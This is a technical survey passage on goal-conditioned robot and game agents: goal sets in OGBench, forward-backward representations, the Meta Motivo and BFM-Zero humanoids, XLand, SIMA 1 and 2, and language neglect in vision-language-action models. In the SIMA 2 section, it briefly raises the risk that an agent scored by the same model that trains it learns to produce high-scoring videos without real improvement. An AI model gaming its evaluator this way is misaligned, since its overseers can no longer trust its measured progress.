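OGBench gives the agent a complete state as its goal. In the environment with a single cube, a state consists of 28 numbers, which include the position of the cube, the angles and speeds of the robot's joints, and the opening of the gripper. A user who wants the cube in a certain place probably doesn't care about the joints, and the benchmark checks only the position of the cube. But a complete state must also specify the joints, so during training the agent may move the cube to the right place and still count as having failed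 because its elbow is at the wrong angle.

Developers can avoid this by training the agent on cube positions alone. Andrychowicz and colleagues did so with their robot arm, whose goals specified only where the object should be. But this fixes the type of goal before training, so an agent trained on cube positions can't accept a request to turn the cube.

Vélez García and colleagues make the choice part of the input. Along with a target state g, the policy receives a list q with a 1 for each number that matters and a 0 for each number that doesn't. The goal is then a set of states:

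G(g, q) = all states s′ with s′ᵢ = gᵢ wherever qᵢ = 1.

In practice, a match only has to be close, for example within 4 centimetres. If every entry of q is 1, the set contains only the target state. With 28 numbers, there are about 268 million ways to choose which ones matter. Relabelling works as before, except that reaching a state now counts as success for every set that contains it.

Across the cube and drawer tasks and five learning algorithms, average success on the official goals rose from 24.5% with complete target states to 55.0% with goal sets. Agents trained only on the official type of goal scored 60.6%, so the flexibility lowered success by about six points on average. In the point mazes, where the state is only a position, all three versions scored between 47% and 48%. Goal sets did worse in the medium ant maze, where success fell from 82% to 54% with one algorithm and from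 61% to 30% with another.

Goal sets also make it possible to compare different types of goal for the same trained network. Vélez García and colleagues did this with one robot arm and one cube, using 100 attempts for each type of goal:

| What has to match | Trained with goal sets | Trained with complete states |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 100% | 93% |
| Cube position, in the air | 99% | 65% |
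| Gripper position | 98% | 78% |
| Gripper position and angle | 99% | 72% |
| Gripper position, angle and opening | 85% | 59% |
| Cube angle | 57% | 58% |
| Cube position and angle | 29% | 52% |

The network trained with goal sets passes the retraining test on all seven types of goal, since only its input changes, though its success rates range from 29% to 100%. Nobody trained specialists for most of these goals, but the last column gives a minimum estimate of what is achievable. The two networks do about equally well on the cube's angle, so the low score there could mean that turning a cube is hard. On position and angle together, the other network reaches 52%, so the first network's 29% is well short of what is possible. Vélez García and colleagues suggest that the recordings may contain too few suitable examples, or that practising many types of goal at once may cause interference.

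Goal sets still can't express some ordinary requests. In this comparison, an attempt counted as successful if the state matched the goal at any moment, so a cube that slid through the right place and kept going would pass. Goal sets also can't express a request to move the cube without bumping into the drawer, because the final state doesn't record how the cube got there.

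## Humanoid controllers that accept any reward function

A reward function can express a request such as "go to the shelf, but stay out of the kitchen" by awarding points at the shelf and deducting them in the kitchen. Universal successor features approximators accept new reward functions, but only those built from events that researchers chose in advance. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) removed this restriction with *forward-backward representations*. The agent first explores without rewards. A user can then supply a formula that scores states, and the agent obtains a policy for it by taking an average, with no further training or planning.

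### Predicting where a policy leads

The *successor measure* M extends the idea of successor features. Instead of counting a few chosen events, it records how much time a policy spends in each state, with later steps discounted. In the corridor of four cells, with a discount of 0.9, suppose that an agent in cell 1 can either walk to cell 3 and stay there or walk to cell 4 and stay there. The discounted number of steps it spends in each cell is:

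| Policy | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at cell 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Stop at cell 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 7.29 |

As with successor features, multiplying each entry by its reward and adding up the results gives the value of the policy. If a step in cell 3 earns one point and a step in cell 4 earns two, the first policy is worth 8.1 and the second 0.81 + 14.58 = 15.39. If the rewards are the other way round, the same table gives 16.2 and 8.91. In general,

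Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · r(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′.

Since every policy would need its own table, Touati and Ollivier approximate all the tables with two neural networks:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ B(s′) · ρ(s′).

The backward network B outputs a list of d numbers that describes s′ as a destination. The forward network F outputs a list of the same length that describes where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. FᵀB is the dot product of the two lists, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that comes from s′. The label z is also a list of d numbers, so there is a policy for every possible list.

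Training uses the same kind of correction as Q-learning. The predicted time in s′ should equal any time the agent spends there now, plus the discounted time predicted from the next state. Every observed move is a training example, whether or not it would have earned a reward.

### Turning a reward into a policy

When a user supplies a reward function r, the agent encodes it as

z = E[B(s) r(s)].

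The agent takes a sample of states from its training data, multiplies each state's list B(s) by the reward for that state, and averages the results to get z. If the user wants it to reach a single state g, z is B(g), apart from a scaling factor that doesn't affect the best policy. If the user also wants it to avoid state k, the agent subtracts a multiple of B(k).

Substituting the approximation of M into the formula for Q gives

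Q(s, a) = Σ F(s, a, z)ᵀ B(s′) ρ(s′) r(s′) = F(s, a, z)ᵀ z.

F doesn't depend on s′, so we can move it outside the sum. The remaining sum is the average that defines z. The agent then acts greedily, always taking the action with the highest Fᵀz.

This works because z both encodes the reward and labels the policy. During training, the algorithm defines policy z as the one that chooses the action that maximizes F(s, a, z)ᵀz. The policy for a given reward therefore always takes the best action according to its own value function. Such a policy is optimal by a standard result in reinforcement learning, so if F and B were exact, the agent would have the best policy for every reward.

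Touati and Ollivier tested the method in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in Ms Pacman. With enough numbers in each list, it reached target positions about as well as agents trained specifically to reach targets. It could also go around forbidden areas and head for the nearer of two targets, which those agents could not do without more training. For these two tasks, they show examples of successful routes but don't give success rates.

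### Different rewards with the same code

A short list of numbers cannot distinguish between all rewards. Take three equally likely states, with lists of two numbers:

| State | B | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

For the first reward, z is a third of (1, 0) plus a third of (0, 1), which is (1/3, 1/3). For the second, z is a third of (1, 1), which is also (1/3, 1/3). Since z is the same, the policy is the same. If the states are rooms, the robot behaves identically for a user who wants it in room 1 or 2 and a user who wants it in room 3.

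The cause is an error in the model's predictions. Since B(3) = B(1) + B(2), the model predicts that every policy spends as much time in room 3 as in rooms 1 and 2 together. This is false for a policy that stays in room 1, but if it were true, every policy would earn the same total under either reward. A reward of 1 in rooms 1 and 2 and −1 in room 3 has the code (0, 0), the same code as a reward of 0 everywhere.

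A third number would solve the problem here. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action. A robot whose joints can take any angle has infinitely many combinations. With fewer numbers than combinations, the predicted values for some rewards can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. Wrong values don't always lead to bad actions, as Schaul and colleagues found in their mazes, but optimal behaviour is no longer guaranteed.

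Touati and Ollivier give a guarantee for approximate representations: the loss of reward is at most proportional to the average error. But with a discount of 0.98, to guarantee a total reward within 10% of the largest conceivable total, the errors in the predicted times, summed over all states, must be less than 0.1% of the total time.

Short lists tend to lose fine detail first. With 25 numbers in the four-room maze, the agent often stopped next to its goal. With 75, its map of values was much sharper, and about 100 were enough to navigate in Ms Pacman. Developers can also choose which information to keep. In Ms Pacman, B received only the player's position, so the agent could handle any reward based on position but not, for example, one based on how many pellets were left.

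Training is also difficult because F depends on the policies and the policies are defined by F, so both keep changing together and may never settle. Zheng and colleagues point out that you can check for this by adding the same bonus to every state. This doesn't change which policy is best, so a correct F should give the same output with or without the bonus. In simple test problems, the original method had difficulty converging.

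Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor measure of one fixed policy, the one that produced the training data. For each new reward, it then chooses the actions that improve on that policy. One round of improvement generally doesn't produce the best possible policy, so one-step FB isn't guaranteed to be optimal even in theory. It still performed 24% better on average across ten simulated domains. For the rewards in those tests, stable training mattered more than the original method's guarantee of optimality, which that method could not meet in practice.

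### A humanoid that learns from human movement

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) applied forward-backward representations to a simulated human body. A *behavioural foundation model* is a policy that learns general behaviour in advance and then takes many kinds of task as prompts. The body's state is described by 358 numbers, and 30 times a second the policy sets the 69 numbers that control its joints. The policy has no information about the body's surroundings and doesn't handle objects.

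The original method earned only about 10% of the specialists' reward on this body and never reached a target pose or followed a motion successfully. The agent roughly learned to stand up but could not stay standing. It explored only by adding random noise to its actions, which rarely produces useful movements in a body that falls over so easily.

Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore added 8,902 motion-capture recordings of people walking, dancing and doing everyday activities, about 29 hours in total. The recordings have no labels and show only how the body moved, not the control signals that would produce the movement. The algorithm encodes each one as the average of B over its states, which gives a z. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish the recorded states from those the policy visits when it receives that z. The policy then earns a bonus for states that the discriminator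 classifies as recorded. Its training objective is

F(s, a, z)ᵀ z + α · Q_human(s, a, z),

where Q_human is the expected future bonus and α is its weight. The agent still practises in simulation, for 30 million steps, but the bonus steers it towards human movements.

The mix of practice goals also matters. In training, 60% of the z's come from recordings, 20% from single states and 20% from random lists. All the scores dropped substantially when the researchers used only random lists, and using only recordings made the agent worse on rewards and no better at imitation.

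The finished model, Meta Motivo, accepts three kinds of prompt. For a reward function, it calculates z from 100,000 sampled states. For a target pose, it uses B of that pose as z. For a motion to imitate, it calculates a new z at each moment from the next few frames. In each case, the same network receives z as a list of 256 numbers.

The researchers compared it with specialists that they trained separately for each reward, pose or motion:

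| Prompt and measure | Specialists | Shared controller | Average share of specialist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 rewards, points out of 300 | 250 | 152 | 61% |
| 50 poses, success rate | 98% | 48% | 48% |
| 990 unseen motions, success rate | 94% | 83% | 88% |

The controller succeeds at reaching a pose if the body comes close enough to it at any time, but succeeds at imitating a motion only if the body stays close throughout. The shared controller does best at imitation, the task most like its training.

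A larger network with a different architecture narrowed these gaps, reaching 72% of the specialists' score on rewards, 67% on poses and 89% on motions. So part of the original shortfall came from the size or design of the network. The length of the lists also mattered. With 32 or 64 numbers, the controller did not learn the hardest tasks at all, such as cartwheels and some yoga poses. With 512, performance fell again, probably because the rest of the network was too small for such long lists.

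### Walking and handstands

The average for rewards hides large differences:

| Type of reward | Specialists | Shared controller | Average share of specialist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 274 | 245 | 89% |
| Moving upright | 251 | 219 | 87% |
| Holding a position on the ground | 275 | 194 | 71% |
| Moving while crouched | 271 | 179 | 67% |
| Raising the arms | 267 | 153 | 57% |
| Crawling | 211 | 75 | 48% |
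| Rotating | 252 | 108 | 40% |
| Jumping | 91 | 35 | 38% |
| Handstand | 251 | 41 | 16% |

Specialists score 251 on both moving upright and doing a handstand, while the shared controller scores 219 on moving upright and 41 on the handstand. Since the specialists score the same on both, the shared controller's gap can't be due to handstands being harder to score on. By the competence test, these goals are not interchangeable for this controller.

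Results differ similarly within a single type. The controller scored 131 when rewarded for staying still in a face-down crawling position, close to the specialist's 146, but 23 to the specialist's 292 when it had to crawl at speed. It also never reached 16 of the 50 target poses, although specialists reached 13 of those 16 every time. Ten of the 16 were on the ground, such as lying on one side or doing a push-up. Some of the 16 were near misses, since the controller spent much of its time fairly close to several of the sitting poses.

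Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the controller struggles with tasks far from the recordings, especially movements on the ground. It can still handle an unfamiliar reward when the movement is common, such as walking with the arms in different positions, rather than rare, such as walking on the hands. On nine rewards that combined walking with particular arm positions, it averaged 74% of the specialists' score.

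The bonus for human movement could contribute to this pattern in two ways. It may lead the policy to practise unusual movements less, leaving F and B with fewer examples to learn from. It also rewards the policy for resembling the recordings, which conflicts with maximising Fᵀz when the best way to earn a reward looks unlike anything in them. The experiments don't separate these two explanations. A user can't switch the bonus off after training because its effects are already built into the network.

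For ordinary requests, the bonus can help. Fifty human raters watched videos of the shared controller and the specialists, and judged that they succeeded about equally often on the reward tasks, despite the difference in points. They rated the shared controller as more natural in 83% of cases and the specialist in 4%. A formula for moving forward doesn't measure whether the motion looks human, which most users would probably want. So a lower score may partly reflect preferences that the formula left out.

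Tirinzoni and colleagues also tested a planner with a separate, replaceable reward function, and its performance varied between goals too. The planner used the simulator itself to predict the results of its actions. It scored 255 at moving upright, slightly better than the specialists, but only 4 on the handstand. Even with perfect predictions, a planner has to find a good sequence of actions, and a limited search may find one for some goals and not for others. The planner took at least 30 minutes to complete a ten-second episode, whereas the shared controller took about 12 seconds, most of it spent calculating z.

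### From simulation to a physical robot

A physical robot can't measure its complete state, and its weight and friction never exactly match the simulation. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 controllable joints. The researchers varied masses, friction and other physical properties during training, and added penalties for dangerous behaviour, such as pushing a joint to its limit. The policy received only what the robot's sensors can measure and a short history of measurements and actions. F, B and the other networks used in training also received the full simulated state. The human recordings came from a set of 40 motions, each several minutes long.

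These changes reduced performance most on reward prompts. Compared with an idealised version that had access to the full state and trained without the physical variations, BFM-Zero was about 2% worse at imitation, 11% worse at reaching poses and 26% worse at earning rewards. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons for the larger drop on rewards. Their reward functions give points in relatively few states, so small mistakes can lose a lot of reward. Also, z depends on which states are in the sample, so repeating the calculation for the same reward can produce a different policy. When the reward was for standing still, a few of these policies did very badly.

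On the physical robot, one trained model followed recorded walks, dances and fighting moves, and moved smoothly from one target pose to another. Given reward functions, it walked at a specified speed, crouched, sat down and raised its arms. Adding two rewards made it walk backwards with its arms raised. When someone pulled the robot to the ground while it was prompted to stand with its arms outstretched, it got up and returned to the pose. This is good evidence that a model can pass the behaviour test and the retraining test outside simulation, but weak evidence about competence, because Li and colleagues chose a few tasks to demonstrate and did not compare the results with specialists on the same robot.

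A search procedure can also improve a weak prompt without changing the network. Starting from the usual z, it tries similar z's in simulation, keeps those that work best, and repeats the search around them. With a 4-kilogram weight attached to its torso, the robot balanced on one leg for less than five seconds using the original z and more than 15 seconds using the improved one. A similar search over a sequence of z's reduced the error in a leap by about 29% after the ground's friction had changed.

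Since only z changed, the network already contained a better policy for these conditions than the one the standard formula selected. Some poor scores may therefore come from a poor choice of z rather than a missing skill. This kind of search can't help if none of the network's policies can do the task. It also requires time for repeated attempts and a way to score each one.

### What "any reward" means in practice

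These controllers can turn any formula that scores states into a z and act on it without retraining, but they won't necessarily score well on it. They do well if z, a list of a few hundred numbers, preserves the differences that matter to the user, and if training included the rewarded states often enough. The humanoid controllers also do better when a good solution looks like something in the recordings.

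Some parts of a reward have no effect on the policy. Many of the humanoid rewards penalize forceful control signals, but this penalty doesn't change z because B describes only states. The controller moves gently only to the extent that it learned to from human recordings.

Tirinzoni and colleagues also changed the formula for z, because the original worked less well. They multiply each reward r by e^(10r). Under the original formula, a state with a reward of 0.5 counts half as much as a state with a reward of 1. Under the new one, it counts about 1/300 as much, so if a user gives half marks for a half-raised arm, that pose counts for almost nothing.

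Other objectives can't be written as a score for each state. Suppose a user wants a robot to divide its time equally between four rooms. Another minute in the kitchen is useful only if the robot has spent less time there than elsewhere, so a fixed score for being in the kitchen can't express the request unless the state also records how long the robot has spent in each room.

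## Game-playing agents that take instructions in language

A user who wants a robot to divide its time equally between four rooms can say so without knowing how to program, but someone then has to decide whether the robot did what it was told.

Instructions can also combine known words into new goals. Twenty verbs and 50 nouns give 1,000 two-word instructions, and an agent may receive many that never occurred in its training. But knowing the words isn't always enough. An agent may have lit many campfires and put out many torches and still not know which key puts out a campfire.

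### Goals made from logical statements

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, studied how agents handle combined goals when success is easy to judge. Their agents, developed at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), played in XLand, a simulated 3D world with ramps, coloured objects and up to three players. Each goal combined statements from a set of about 200, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the opponent can see me", using "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, one player's goal is "I see the opponent" and the other's is "the opponent does not see me". Joining three alternatives with "or", each made of three statements, gives more than 10¹⁸ possible goals.

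The simulator can check every statement, so it can score every formula:

r(s) = max over alternatives i of (min over statements j in i of φᵢⱼ(s)),

where φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 if the statement is true in state s and 0 if it is false. An alternative counts only if all its statements are true, and one such alternative is enough. The agent earns a point for each step on which its goal is satisfied, up to 900 in a two-minute game. It sees the formula and its own view of the world, but not the reward.

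The goal "A or B" has at least as high a value as A alone, because an agent can always ignore B. Stooke and colleagues built this into the network, which estimates the value of each alternative separately and focuses on one if its estimated value is higher than that of the whole formula. The same shortcut doesn't work for "and", because an agent that is good at holding a sphere and good at hiding may be unable to do both at once.

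Most random goals are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn from, so the training system kept only tasks on which the agent reliably did better than random actions but did not yet score highly. Early agents also earned rewards for satisfying a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged them to change things. Without these measures, the agent learned nothing useful.

Instead of reporting an average, Stooke and colleagues compared the agent's score on each goal with the best result from a set of trained agents, and then looked at how these percentages were spread across goals:

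| Measure on test tasks | After two generations | After five generations |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward at all | 91% | 95% |
| Score reached on 90% of goals | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

The median can exceed 100% because a new agent can beat the agents that set the standard. Between the second and fifth generations, the score on weak goals rose from about 29% of the median to about 73%. The rise was partly by design, because the researchers considered scores on weak goals as well as typical ones when choosing which agents to keep training. The 5% of tasks on which the agent earned no reward may be impossible, since it earned some reward on every task that humans could solve.

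Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 test tasks by hand, including capture the flag and stopping a ball from rolling onto a certain floor, and kept them out of training. The agent averaged 585 points out of 900, which is at least 65% of the best possible score. It tended to try things until it recognised that it had reached its goal. This works for many goals, so some of the agent's broad success may come from persistence and an ability to recognise success, with little planning for the particular goal.

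### SIMA 1 and the problem of judging success

SIMA 1 took instructions in ordinary English instead of formulas. Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, trained it in more than ten 3D environments, including commercial games such as Goat Simulator 3. The agent saw only the screen and acted only through a keyboard and mouse. It learned more than 600 skills, such as "turn left" and "climb the ladder", according to *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the agent's successor.

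*Lumine* (2025), a report on another game-playing agent, points out that commercial games typically give outside programs no access to their internal state. No program can look up whether the agent has chopped down the right tree. Abi Raad and colleagues therefore judged success with software that detects on-screen text, such as a message that a task is complete, and with people who watched videos of the agent. The software is cheap to run but works only for goals that leave a recognisable trace on the screen. Human judges can handle almost any goal but cost more and sometimes disagree.

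Google DeepMind (2024) describes two sources for the instructions in the training data. In some recordings, one person told another what to do. In others, someone played freely and afterwards wrote instructions that would have led to the same actions, so those instructions could not have influenced the play. An agent may learn to predict the actions from the screen alone and ignore the words, as some robot models do.

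SIMA 1 succeeded in 34% of attempts, compared with 60% for human players, according to *One Agent, Many Environments*, a summary of the work. It also succeeded more than 1.5 times as often as versions trained on a single game. Practice in other games evidently helped, so the single-game versions' scores would have been a poor estimate of the best achievable score.

### Turning a language model into a player

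SIMA 1 learned the meanings of words only from its gameplay recordings, so it could not understand words that players never used in them. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) started instead from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's general-purpose language model, which can also process images.

The model receives the instruction, recent images of the screen, and what it and the user have written so far. It replies with text in a fixed format, which a simple program converts into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. The reply can also include private reasoning or a message to the user. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", the model worked out that this meant the red house, then walked there.

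Training began with imitation. Most of the data were recordings of people playing, cut into pieces with one instruction each. A much smaller set, called *bridge data*, added reasoning and dialogue that a larger Gemini model wrote to match the recorded actions. The researchers also mixed in some of Gemini's original training data, which they found crucial for preserving the model's other abilities.

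The agent then practised by reinforcement learning on tasks that each consisted of a saved game, an instruction and a function that checked for success. People suggested most of the tasks while exploring the games, and the researchers removed those that a human couldn't finish in time. This made training more efficient, but it also limited the agent's practice to feasible goals that somebody could check.

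Bolton and colleagues made the tests stricter than those for SIMA 1. On some tasks, the success message had to stay on the screen for several seconds, or the agent had to stop acting once it had finished, so an agent that reached the right outcome by chance and kept acting would fail. Other tests required the agent to complete every instruction in a series. For tasks without an automatic check, five people rated each video of the agent's play.

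### Success in familiar games

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that SIMA 2 completed 65% of the tasks in the games used for training, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for human players. All attempts started from saved games that were not in the training data, and Bolton and colleagues describe the tasks as held out. But the maps, menus and items were familiar, so this is an easier test than playing an unfamiliar game.

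The human players had experience with these games but often ran out of time. Some time limits were as short as three seconds, and the players also lost time to inattention and slow connections. Their score is therefore not the highest achievable.

Bolton and colleagues divided the tasks into eight kinds of skill. SIMA 2 came close to the human players at handling objects and at interactions such as using a machine or talking to a character. It was further behind at gathering resources and at combat, which includes hunting. To catch a deer in Valheim, a Viking survival game, the player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly. If the deer runs, chasing it takes split-second decisions and some luck.

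SIMA 2 was further behind the humans in combat than in handling objects, so by the competence test these two kinds of goal are not interchangeable for it. Combat is hard for people too, and their scores rose substantially without the time limit, but that difficulty doesn't explain why the gap was wider. An instruction to hunt a deer is no harder to understand than one to pick up a stone, so SIMA 2's weakness is probably mostly in carrying out the instruction. It also has trouble with very long tasks, partly because its memory is short.

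### Success in unfamiliar games

For a harder test, Bolton and colleagues used two games absent from SIMA 2's gameplay training. These were ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village, and Minecraft, where they used 50 types of task from the MineDojo benchmark. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each game. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up an object right beside it.

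In Minecraft, SIMA 2 succeeded at least once on 26 of the 50 types of task, while SIMA 1 succeeded on only two, digging up dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 never succeeded on the other 24 types. Each type had 15 different starting conditions, and failing from all of them doesn't prove that the agent completely lacked the skill. If its true success rate on a task were 5%, it would fail all 15 attempts about 46% of the time.

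People who had never played these games also did badly, succeeding in about 32% of their first attempts at a selection of the tasks in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft. Bolton and colleagues conclude that SIMA 2 is approaching the performance of a human beginner, but they warn against reading much into the comparison. People more often ran out of time, whereas the agent more often explored badly. People also improved so quickly that they no longer counted as beginners after two or three tasks.

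### Knowledge from text and training on actions

SIMA 2 could have learned what a campfire is from Gemini's original training, and how to walk up to one from the gameplay. Bolton and colleagues tested the effect of the original training alone by having ordinary Gemini models play the training games. Despite considerable effort to find prompts that would make the models produce valid actions, the small model succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. General knowledge was therefore far from enough, even in the stronger model.

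There is no equally direct test of what the general language model contributes. SIMA 1, which had gameplay training but no general language model, scored 31%, less than half of SIMA 2's score. But SIMA 2 also had different data and further training, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the language model. A fair test would give the same gameplay training as SIMA 2 to a model that had not been trained on general text.

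Some individual successes are easier to attribute. SIMA 2 follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay instructions were in English. It also interprets an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. Its understanding of these instructions must have come from Gemini, and its ability to carry them out from gameplay. This combination lets the agent use one skill for many differently worded goals, but it doesn't give the agent skills it lacks.

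Of the two unfamiliar games, ASKA is the better test of whether skills such as gathering and using menus carry over from other games. There is a great deal of text about Minecraft, so Gemini could already have learned which tools and materials a task needs. ASKA only became available in June 2024, and Bolton and colleagues chose it partly because it would be new to Gemini. Ordinary knowledge about fires and shelters would still help in ASKA, though.

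Learning to play games lowered the model's scores on other tests. In relative terms, SIMA 2 scored about 8% lower than the original model on a test of programming, 15% lower in mathematics and 20% lower in science. Bolton and colleagues call these reductions modest.

SIMA 2 can also take instructions from a larger model, such as Gemini Pro. In one demonstration, a user told the combined system to do the opposite of everything it was told from then on. Gemini Pro reversed each later request before passing it to SIMA 2, so "go right" became "go left." The example shows flexible use of language, but Bolton and colleagues give no success rate for such requests.

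### Practising self-generated tasks

SIMA 2 can also improve in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes a task that looks achievable from the current situation, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. The researchers adjusted the scoring instructions so that the scores would agree with human preferences on a small set of attempts, and treated 50 as the threshold for success. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts. This training changes its weights, so the improvement doesn't count towards the retraining test.

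Bolton and colleagues first tried this in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and opening a workshop's menu. At the start, SIMA 2 reached the threshold on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it reached the threshold on all of them and scored higher on average than people who had played for several hours. It learned, for example, to put out a campfire.

Practice removed the outright failures on these tasks, which suggests that many of them came from inexperience with the game. SIMA 2 may not have become equally good at every task, since scores of 55 and 95 both count as successes. The list also covers only part of one game, so a decline in other games would not appear in these results.

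The scores also need some caution, because the same model measured the improvement and supplied the training signal. An agent trained this way may learn to produce videos that score well without getting better at the task. A second experiment partly checks for this. In it, the task-setting model chose the practice tasks and could concentrate on weak skills, including using ASKA's unusual crafting menu. When people then gave the agent instructions, it got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

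In a third experiment, SIMA 2 practised in photorealistic city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that creates interactive 3D worlds. It improved on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes where it had not practised. Most of these tasks involved finding and walking to something, so the results show little about whether practising one kind of skill improves another.

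*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) proposes a different source of practice, small games coded by a language model. The model writes each game for a chosen skill, such as aiming at a moving target, along with a program that checks success from the game's internal state. As in XLand, the check doesn't depend on how an attempt looks on video. The agent can use these games to practise skills it is weak at, such as combat, as long as the model can turn each goal into a working test.

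## Robots that see the scene and neglect the instruction

SIMA 2 is a general language model adapted to play games, and vision-language-action models (VLAs) apply the same idea to robots. A VLA starts as a pretrained model that processes images and text and then learns to imitate recordings of robots performing tasks. Each recording comes with an instruction, but a VLA can learn to reproduce the movements without learning how the instruction relates to them.

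### From images and words to movement

A VLA receives pictures from one or more cameras and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove". The pretrained model turns both into lists of numbers. A second network, the *action head*, uses those numbers to produce a short sequence of movements, including where the gripper should go and whether it should open or close. The robot carries out the sequence, the cameras take new pictures, and the process repeats, usually with the same instruction until the task is finished.

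Several recent VLAs, including Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7, produce movements by *flow matching*. The action head starts with random numbers a₀ and gradually turns them into a movement a. During training, the algorithm mixes the two,

a_t = (1 − t) · a₀ + t · a,

with t between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture, the images and the instruction, and has to predict the difference a − a₀. Its score depends only on how close the prediction is. If the images already determine which movement the recording contains, the network can predict just as well without the instruction.

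Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles household objects. It has four suites of ten tasks each. In Spatial, the arm puts a black bowl on a plate, and the instruction identifies the bowl by its location, such as "next to the cookie box". In Object, it puts a named grocery item in a basket. In Goal, all ten tasks take place in the same scene but have different goals, such as putting a bowl on the stove or in a drawer. The tasks in Long have more steps.

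Many VLAs succeed in over 95% of attempts, but *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that each test task repeats a training task. The instruction, objects, background and definition of success are the same, and only the starting positions differ slightly. A policy could therefore do well by memorising 40 movements and making small adjustments.

### Blank and nonsense instructions

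In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on tasks altered in seven ways, including changes to the camera angle, the lighting, the robot's starting pose and the wording of the instructions. Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the strongest models, fell only from 97% to 82%.

A model may cope with new wording because it understands the instruction or because it barely uses it. To find out which, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success on the Object suite hardly changed. Replacing the camera images with black ones reduced success almost to zero in the models they tested.

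Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd". The robot arm made nearly the same movement as before and reached for the salad dressing. They give no success rate for this example. In other examples, the arm picked up a can of soup that stood where the dressing usually was, and grasped at the empty spot when they removed the dressing.

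Blank and meaningless instructions are weak tests because they have no correct response, and carrying out the usual task is a reasonable guess. A clear request for a different object is a better test. Fei and colleagues tried this too, for example by changing "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" with both items in view. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually carried on with the original task, so these models fail the behaviour test on such requests.

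### Policies trained without language

If a policy doesn't need its instructions, another policy that has never had any should do about as well. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a VLA with the instructions hidden and compared it with a standard version of the same model. They used LIBERO and RoboCasa, a simulator of kitchen tasks:

| Tests | With instructions | Without instructions |
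|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

On RoboCasa and three of the LIBERO suites, the policy without instructions did almost as well as the standard one, or slightly better. In those three suites, each scene has only one task, so the policy can infer the task from the images. These tests can't distinguish a policy that follows its instructions from one that ignores them.

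In Goal, the pictures don't show which of the ten tasks the user wants. The policy without instructions succeeded in 9.8% of attempts, about the rate expected from picking a task at random and performing it perfectly. The standard policy reached 97.4%, so a VLA can learn to use language when its training tasks require it. In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues report that blank instructions caused a significant drop only on Long. This is puzzling because a policy without an instruction should also do badly on Goal, unless some other cue identifies the task.

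Removing the instructions changed the policy's average success rate on RoboCasa by only three points, but the effect varied widely between goals. Without instructions, the policy was better at putting a bottle in a cabinet (70% success, against 46% with them) and much worse at moving an object from a plate to a bowl (26% against 60%). Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain differences this large, and the instruction evidently mattered for some goals.

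Lian and colleagues also trained both versions on two large collections of recordings from real robots. The version without instructions, which used only the pictures, ended with a prediction error of 0.13, about 60% higher than the standard version's 0.08. They describe these figures as comparable, but the difference shows that the instructions helped with prediction. In simulated tests that looked different from the recordings, the version without instructions almost never succeeded, while the standard version succeeded in 55% of attempts.

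### A limit on what the instruction can add

Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with a short argument from information theory. Let v be what the cameras show, ℓ the instruction and a the recorded action. The *conditional entropy* H(ℓ | v) measures, in bits, how uncertain you are about the instruction after seeing the scene. If n instructions are equally likely, it is log₂(n). When you also see the action, the remaining uncertainty is H(ℓ | a, v). The difference between the two is the *conditional mutual information*:

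I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v).

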